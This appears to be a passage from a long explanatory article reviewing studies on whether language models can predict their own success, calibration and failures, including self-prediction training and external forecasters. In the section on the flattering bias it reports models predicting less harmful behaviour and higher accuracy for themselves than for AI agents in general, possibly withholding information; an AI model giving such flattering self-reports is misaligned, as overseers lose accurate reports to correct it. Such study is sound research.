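| Five harder ones | 70% | 1 | +$2 | −$3 |
| All ten | 80% on average | 5 | +$6 | $0 |

The model is overconfident about both groups of contracts, but this costs it money only on the harder group, where it raises the estimate from below 50% to above 50%. The model still correctly rates the easier group higher, so it would earn $3 if it declined every contract it rated below 80%, even with no better information about any of them.

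In the experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row and could still see its earlier decisions, code and results. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the models originally tested could solve and 193 that all of them failed. They built 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts overall were solvable. A perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract, while accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing overall. The design leaves out tasks that only some of the models could solve, so a model could forecast well just by recognising what is hard for language models in general.

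Experience of failure helped some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the ideal rate. Its discrimination did not improve, but like the model in the table, it earned more by declining the contracts it already ranked lowest. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the same sequences and made roughly zero profit. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

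The prompt told the models that failing a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following that advice after a failure, though GPT-4.1 was given the same advice. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so whatever they learned was lost when the conversation ended.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. For each level of earnings *w*, they looked for a cut-off, a stated chance above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Such cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions of every model. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, which makes it possible to work out the value *u* that a model places on each level of earnings:

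*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

The scale is arbitrary, so *u*(0) can be set to 0 and *u*(1) to 1. A cut-off of 60% at zero earnings then gives *u*(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as winning one. All of the models were risk-averse in this way. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, but were bad because the estimates were over-optimistic.

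The good fit of the cut-offs gives this only limited support, because a model that accepts everything fits a cut-off perfectly, and because the models wrote the percentage and the decision on the same line, which encourages consistency between the two. The equation makes *u* rise with earnings for any cut-offs strictly between 0% and 100%, so the consistent rise that Barkan and colleagues point to, which is what a rational agent should show, adds no evidence.

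### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's forecasts to improve as it gained information about a task. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

Most of the ten models did not improve as expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten were significantly better at discrimination, or telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, after the work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early and then fell, because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would solve and more slowly on those they would fail, so the gap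 widened and then closed. Models that reason at length were no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of success made before, during and after work on 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running the same model as the one that did the work, made the estimates. Before the work, it could read the project's files but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

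| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks. Before attempting them, it forecast an average success rate of 99%, so its forecasts could hardly differ from one task to another. After seeing its patches, it lowered its prediction to 77%.

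For all three models, the AUC was slightly higher when the agent estimated its chance of success before the work than after it, although it had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent looking at a finished patch pays more attention to how plausible the patch looks and less to how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance and identified the main risk, which was that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find without documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

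The explanation is reasonable, but the difference may be chance. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, and the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap heavily, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't clearly help.

Estimates made partway through an attempt were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Stopping work whenever confidence fell sharply would have cancelled many attempts that succeeded.

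Confidence rose during the work for the Claude models in one study and fell for the Claude model in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and observers. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to watch for signs of confusion. A change in confidence may reflect how the question was asked more than how the work is going.

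*Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly found that in long web-browsing tasks, agents' confidence predicted failure poorly until near the end, when the prediction improved sharply. This held for three ways of asking for confidence. Average confidence halfway through was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. An agent that has nearly finished can tell whether it has found what it was looking for, but by then it has done most of the work.

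### What looking for bugs changed

Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and brought them closer to the real success rates for all three models. The calibration error (the average gap between stated chances and actual success rates, across groups of similar estimates) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

When a model is overconfident, any instruction that lowers its estimates will improve its calibration, even if the model has learned nothing about the patch. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction only made the model less confident overall. Rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula reduced the calibration error to 0.01, but the rescaled estimates still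 barely distinguished good patches from bad ones.

The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell 16 and 8. This suggests that the search for bugs found some real faults. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%, and the fix did fail. But neither model's difference was statistically significant, and reviewing a patch this way cost about twice as much. This method also can't help anyone decide whether to start a task, because it needs a finished patch.

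### Results from late 2026

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer models to estimate their chances of success before attempting tasks in a command-line terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large model with publicly available weights, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small ones. Each model attempted every task 32 times, so the success rates are more precise than they would be from single attempts. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder one, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell.

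GLM-5.2 has less room to be overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B because it solves 73% of the easier benchmark on a single attempt, compared with 42%. Still, the smaller model's predictions are clearly too high in some cases. On a task about login tokens, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) describes a much harder test. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved, badly stated or otherwise unsuitable.

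The model's estimates for the other 87 conjectures averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. The estimates' average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50% or the roughly 0.09 by always saying 10%. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

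Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. Choosing problems with high estimates favors those where the estimate is too high, so even a model with unbiased errors would look overconfident on its own shortlist. Nine successes are also a small sample for measuring how well the estimates separate problems the model can solve from those it can't, and they were not all independent, because the same argument solved some related problems. Khaitan and colleagues tested no other model and suggest repeating the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1.

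### Keeping a record of past results

The contract experiment gave each model at most eight earlier results to learn from, and some models made no use of them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a much longer memory. Its method, XConf, stores every graded task with the model's stated confidence, the result and a short lesson. When the model finishes a new task, the program retrieves the 50 most similar past cases, matched on both the task and the stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model those cases, prompts it for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success share. For example, if the model's initial confidence is 90%, 30 of the 50 similar cases succeeded, and its revised confidence is 70%, the final figure is 65%, the average of 60% and 70%.

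Across nine benchmarks and four models, this method matched or beat one that compares ten separate answers in 23 of 24 tests of how well it distinguished successes from failures, with about a tenth of the computation. Withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points on agent tasks. A record from a different dataset or model usually worked nearly as well, except where the models made different mistakes.

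XConf rates finished work, so these results do not measure forecasting. A version that searched for similar tasks before the attempt could forecast success. It would be close to an error model, since it would attach a success rate to a kind of task. However, it would lack the model's reflections on its own solution, which may provide much of the information.

### Training for better estimates

Other methods change the weights. The usual reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a lucky guess worth as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtracted a penalty:

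reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0.

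On HotpotQA, the question set used in training, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training with the usual reward. On six other sets, it was 0.21, compared with 0.46. The AUC was almost the same on HotpotQA (0.69) as on the new sets (0.68), so the model's ranking of answers by confidence carried over better than its calibration. The new sets covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, but all had short, checkable answers. The model always stated its confidence after answering.

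Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained something closer to P(IK). They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another, so it couldn't base the second reply on the first. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. When a copy claimed to know the answer, it earned 2 points if its answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. When it claimed not to know, it earned 1 point either way. A copy therefore couldn't raise its score by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming not to know.

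Before training, Qwen2.5 3B predicted it would correctly answer 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Park and colleagues summarise the two rates with *d*′, which is 0 when they are equal and rises as they separate. Training raised *d*′ from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three commercial models they tested.

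The gain also appeared when Park and colleagues used a single prompt that allowed "I don't know" as a reply, a format not included in the training. In another test, they taught a smaller model facts about invented events and then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its *d*′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, though it had never practised judging whether it knew them. They also report gains on other datasets and in other languages. These tests all measure factual recall, and Park and colleagues leave reasoning and agent tasks, where success depends on a series of steps, to future work.

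In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B, that stated its confidence at every step of ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The reward depended on how well each stated confidence matched the attempt's eventual outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, but much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. The AUC is better evidence because it measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. At the first step, before the game had responded to any action, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

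Hathidara also separated two abilities that this figure combines: telling which tasks the agent will fail, and telling which attempts at the same task will fail. In ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognise hard tasks sooner, but did not get better at telling good attempts from bad ones. In a second game, TextWorld, it also became somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first three steps. Hathidara trained the agent separately for each game, so the gains do not show that an agent trained in one could forecast its failures in the other.

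## Whether a model knows more about its failures than an outsider does

A small language model became much better at identifying which trivia questions it could answer after Park and colleagues trained it. It may have learned to use some internal sign that it lacks the knowledge. Or it may have learned that questions about obscure people are hard for small language models, which any other model could have learned from the same results. Only the first would be privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an outside predictor with the same evidence lacks.

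To test whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does, researchers usually record how model A behaves on a large set of questions, then train both A and a second model, B, on those records. Both models then predict A's behaviour on new questions. If A has learned only the patterns in the records, B should do about as well, because it can learn them too. If A does better, it is probably using something the records don't contain.

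B may be a better or worse predictor than A in general, so the test has to run in both directions. Here are some invented scores.

| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 65% | 70% |

Model B predicts model A 5 points better than A predicts itself, and B predicts itself 20 points better than A predicts B. The advantage of self-prediction is therefore −5 points for A and +20 for B, which averages 7.5. If general skill and the predictability of each target simply add up, both cancel out of that average. The result for A alone would look like evidence against privileged access, and the result for B alone could exaggerate the advantage.

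### A positive result on short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical question described a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and asked for the second character of the answer the model would give. Others asked whether the answer would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The questions were about properties of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could have ignored the hypothetical and just answered the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues then compared each prediction with the answer the model gave to the prompt in a separate conversation.

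Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Each model then trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On six datasets left out of training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The prompts in these datasets were new, but the properties to be predicted were the same as in training.

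Binder and colleagues trained each model to predict another model's behaviour, using the same number of examples as for self-prediction. Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did.

| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

On average, models predicted their own behavior about 15 points more accurately than other models did. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior 17 points less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the reason, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

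The models had also learned something about how likely each of their possible answers was, although their training labels gave only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The ideal prediction for the second character of its answer gives "a" a probability of 70%. On one set of animal prompts, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 in models trained to predict their own answers, but only to 21.3 in models trained to predict each other's.

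Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behavior by simulating it. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". Another model trying to predict that character would compute its own completion, which might be a different mountain. This is a modest kind of privileged access, since the model needs no knowledge of its habits. People do something similar when they think of an animal and report the second letter of its name.

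Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models couldn't beat the most-common-answer rule when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A whole review is too long for a model to compute internally before it replies. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change their own answers when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The trained models showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

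Predicting an answer is also different from predicting that it will be wrong. A model that would answer 901 to 555 + 446 could simulate that answer and correctly predict that it will contain a 9, without detecting the mistake. Simulating the spread of its answers would help more, because disagreement among them can suggest an error, but a model that would always write 901 would find no disagreement.

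Binder and colleagues think a similar process could help models judge which questions they can answer. They note that Kadavath and colleagues had already run a cross-prediction test on this kind of judgement, with results they describe as mixed but generally positive. Those results are direct evidence that models have privileged access to their own failures, though the models tested were at about the level of GPT-3.

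### Predicting rates of behaviour

An error model has to predict failure rates for whole conditions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions with nine evaluations, covering accuracy on exam questions, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and policy breaches by agents, among other things. It included nine models from six companies. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were tested both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

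In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, such as law or chemistry, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts a rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of zero because the predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

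In most of their experiments, Blandfort and Pawar did no training. They kept the information in the question the same and changed which model the question was about. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour of the model being predicted.

| Information in the question | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
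|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Averaging several models' answers cancels out part of the random error in each, which alone could explain why the average, at 0.35, did better than a single model. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by also comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour separately. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

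Giving a model its own measured rates on other conditions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst and given the same rates, reached 0.28. The models did no better when given their own rates than when given another model's.

These comparisons mean little if all the models behave alike, because then there is nothing private to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation between conditions is specific to one model:

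model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 0.44.

For exam accuracy, the evaluation closest to failure, the share was only about 0.04. Models do badly in the same subjects, so privileged access can add almost nothing. A model's own accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models, compared with 0.43 for its predictions from the exact questions and 0.40 for its predictions about AI agents in general. Ashuach and colleagues' activation study found a similar overlap in failures on single questions. But whole subjects are a coarse condition, since two models that are equally bad at chemistry could still fail on different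 chemistry questions.

The lack of an advantage is more informative where models differ. In one evaluation of whether a model's decisions about people depend on their demographic group, much of the variation was specific to each model, yet a model's predictions about itself and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26. On two evaluations of agents' policy breaches, a model's predictions about itself scored 0.11 and 0.22, while its predictions about agents in general scored −0.09 and 0.02. Other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. The predictor sees only the start of these long agent tasks, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard such tasks are to predict.

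A model's predictions may contain a small self-specific signal. Predictions made from the exact items added some information beyond the average behaviour of the other models, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). However, this correlation could also arise if the model had a general insight into the items and the other models in the group lacked it.

Larger models did not give detectably better self-reports. On four evaluations, the direct self-reports of the three frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a moderate improvement.

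### The flattering bias

Models predicted better results when asked about themselves. On six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. This may contribute to their overconfidence when they forecast their success.

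Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive. It still gives a practical reason to ask a model about AI agents in general rather than about itself, since the general answers predict its behaviour at least as well and have less of the bias. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is weak evidence that it won't. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully establish whether the models lacked the information or were withholding it.

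### Training on the effects of an edit

The untrained models in the 2024 study also predicted their own behavior poorly, so weak results from untrained models don't contradict the study's result for trained ones. Two studies from 2026 trained models to predict how a change to the prompt would affect their answers.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one function from a list of built-in functions.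 Only one of its five solutions did.

If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only such overall frequencies from the model's score, and call the difference skill. Reinforcement learning raised average skill in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and training on one kind of question often improved skill on others.

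Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict one another, but only on how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, while there was an own-model advantage between Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that there is no consistent own-model advantage and that general capability matters at least as much. As with the invented scores above, Qwen's lead over Llama doesn't by itself rule out a smaller own-model advantage.

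*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of behaviour, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The paper's program samples many responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus looks for something unexpected in them. It then proposes causes and tests each one by editing the prompt and sampling again.

One investigation examined a mistake Gemma-3-27B made about a short function, randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. It misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b". The investigation had thus found a failure condition that people can understand.

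Each training example gave a model a conversation that included the model's own response, along with a description of an edit. The model had to predict whether the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate in experiments by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

Training worked well, including on a task it did not include. Users described a personal dispute and gave their own opinion of who was to blame, and Qwen3-8B had to predict whether its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. Before training, it predicted a change every time. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations, were 67% and 12%.

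Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with Llama's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Because the result held both ways, a difference in general ability can't easily explain it. All four trained models matched Opus 4.8 or came close.

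### What the models learn instead

A model can become better at predicting its own failures by learning about the questions. Anyone who reads the randomNum function can suspect that the names "max" and "min" are misleading. Learning to notice such things helps predict the failures of any model they would mislead.

Training also teaches a model how often the target behaves in various ways. An addition model trained on a record of its results could learn that it often fails on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. That would be a real error model, specific to the addition model, but another model could learn it from the same record.

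Models without such training have still learned from text, much of which describes AI assistants, and ordinary training does not reward them for keeping track of their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar think that models answer questions about themselves from the shared picture of AI assistants in this text. Their evidence is that the answers are stable when the question is repeated, similar across models, and nearly as accurate about other models as about the one answering.

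Karvonen and colleagues gave an outsider, Opus 4.8, three tools that translate Gemma's activations into words or labelled features, but none improved its predictions. Its AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. One tool's output mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour fairly often, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The activations may still contain the link in a form that these tools can't extract.

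### When training moves the target

The labels for self-prediction training describe the model as it was before training. The training changes the model's weights, which can change the behaviour the labels describe.

Suppose a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time, and training teaches it to report 40%. If the same training also lowers the true rate to 30%, the report is 10 points too high. A second round could teach it to report 30% while the true rate moves to 27%, and a third could teach it to report 27% while the true rate moves to 26%. The report is accurate only at a fixed point, where another round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged. The shifts shrink in this example, but they aren't guaranteed to.

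Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but by then their behaviour had changed, so scoring them against the old record would have overstated their self-knowledge. The gains were also narrow. Training on rates improved reports of rates but not predictions from the exact items, and training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts but not for general tendencies.

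Another experiment by Binder and colleagues was more encouraging. They took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, though the training data included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, because a model that computes its answer afresh uses its current weights. However, 35.4% was still well below the 49.4% that GPT-4o had reached before the change.

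Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the two kinds of prediction differ. The network computes its answer to a single prompt as it runs, so training can connect a report to that computation. No single run computes a rate across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach the rate as a fact, which goes out of date when the model changes.

Drift isn't always large enough to matter. Zeng and colleagues recomputed their labels during training and found no significant difference in performance. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent drift with a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving its next-token probabilities away from those of the original. They applied it to ordinary conversations, and the model's behaviour there stayed almost the same. Its predictions did not improve, so drift was probably not what had limited them.

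### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is in what the models had to predict. The 2024 models had an advantage in predicting properties of very short answers, which a model could plausibly compute internally before replying. Predicting the effect of an edit may require simulating two long responses, and predicting a rate may require simulating hundreds. The same models lost their advantage when predicting whether they would give in to pushback.

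The studies also gave the outsider different evidence. In the 2024 tests, the second model had to guess which word another model would choose from the prompt alone. In the study of prompt edits, it could read the target's full response, which may have revealed much of the information the target could have used. The choice of models also matters, as the mixed results of Zeng and colleagues show.

Even the same pair of models can give different results. Karvonen and colleagues report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did find privileged access with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had a narrower task, which was to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns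 in its behaviour. Those patterns are quick to learn when every question involves a hint, but nearly 24,000 examples may be too few for behaviour as varied as that in their data. More training on the varied data would test the second explanation.

The evidence for privileged access is currently strongest for the short answer a model is about to give. It is weak for failure rates across conditions, and exam accuracy is a poor test of it because models fail many of the same questions.

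### Useful predictions from outside

A system that has to decide whether to send a sum to a calculator needs an accurate prediction of whether it will get the sum wrong, even if another model could have made the same prediction. Self-prediction can also be convenient, because the model is already processing the task and can act on the prediction at once. But without privileged access, there is no reason to prefer a model's own prediction to a more accurate one from another source.

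Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained separate networks to predict a target model's behavior. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target and reads one of its answers, including the reasoning. One version predicts how likely the target is to give the same answer again, and another predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. The labels come from running the target ten times on the original prompt and, for the second task, ten more times on each shortened prompt.

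With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the measured chance of a repeated answer, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6 from the same text. For the effect of removing part of the prompt, the correlations were 0.653 for the forecaster, 0.417 for GPT-5.4 and 0.522 for Opus. Neither kind of forecast shows whether the answer is right. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the other two models' estimated computation.

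Forecasters that started from the target's weights did better than ones that started from random weights, but this comparison doesn't test privileged access because none started from a different trained model. Another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, did worse than both the forecaster and the two larger models when it read its own reasoning without special training.

The forecasters also needed records of how the model behaved on similar tasks. Levy and colleagues trained one on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, a set of logic puzzles. Its predictions of whether OLMo would repeat an answer had a rank correlation of 0.005 with the measured values, which rose to 0.438 after further training on the puzzles. Privileged access would be most valuable on new kinds of tasks, where nobody has yet recorded how the model behaves.

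## Tracking competence while learning

Most of the error models described so far predict failures in a model with fixed weights. A learner that chooses what to practise has to predict its failures while its weights are changing, and its current failure rate is a poor guide to that choice.

A task's current failure rate doesn't show whether a model can improve at it. Suppose an addition model fails on 70% of sums with a two-column cascade, down from 90% a day earlier. It also fails on every 20-digit multiplication and on 90% of attempts to guess a digit that a computer draws at random. If the model practises wherever its failure rate is highest, it will work on multiplication, which it may be unable to learn, and then on guessing digits, where practice can't help because the digits are random. Many systems practise tasks of medium difficulty instead, but this rule would select guessing coin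 tosses, where the failure rate stays at 50% however much the model practises.

The cascade sums stand out because the model is getting better at them. Competence is a system's current probability of succeeding at a given task, and learning progress is the change in competence over a period of training.

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced learning progress as a guide for machines in his work on artificial curiosity. One of his designs rewarded a controller for reaching situations that its predictive model got wrong, which would keep it watching random noise. Another rewarded improvement in the predictions, so the controller would get no reward for watching noise, because its predictions of noise don't improve. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied the idea to robots. Their system divided a robot's possible experiences into regions, tracked the prediction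 error in each, and favoured regions where the error was falling fastest.

### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

Most systems use recent progress to estimate future progress, which they can't observe. Recent progress is hard to measure when there are thousands of goals. Testing the agent repeatedly on each goal requires many extra trials. Recording only the results of practice avoids those trials, but it misses improvement on goals that the agent hasn't practised lately.

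Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a competence estimator to fill these gaps. Their agent is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million weights, which learns by reinforcement learning to reach goals in a text game. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene. MAGELLAN works in a loop:

1. A second version of the same language model reads the goal. A small network turns the last token's activations into *C*(*g*), the estimated probability that the agent will reach goal *g*.
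2. The agent attempts a goal, and the program stores the goal with the outcome *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the 5,000 most recent outcomes.
3. The program trains the estimator on these outcomes with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss for a yes-or-no outcome: −*r* log *C*(*g*) − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *C*(*g*)). Training uses newer outcomes more often, since older ones describe an agent that has since changed.
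4. After each update, the program saves the estimator's trained weights, keeping the last 100 versions.
5. For each goal, the program compares the newest version's estimate with the oldest version's. The difference is the absolute learning progress, |*C*_now(*g*) − *C*_past(*g*)|.
6. The program picks the next goal with a probability proportional to its absolute learning progress. It picks some goals at random, starting with all of them and falling to 20%.

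An outcome on one goal also changes the estimates for goals that the language model represents similarly. Both versions of the estimator can therefore predict competence on a goal that the agent has never attempted, so MAGELLAN can detect progress on that goal that came from practising others.

The following table shows the calculation for three goals, using invented estimates. The last column shows the results of a rule that allocates practice in proportion to each goal's failure rate.

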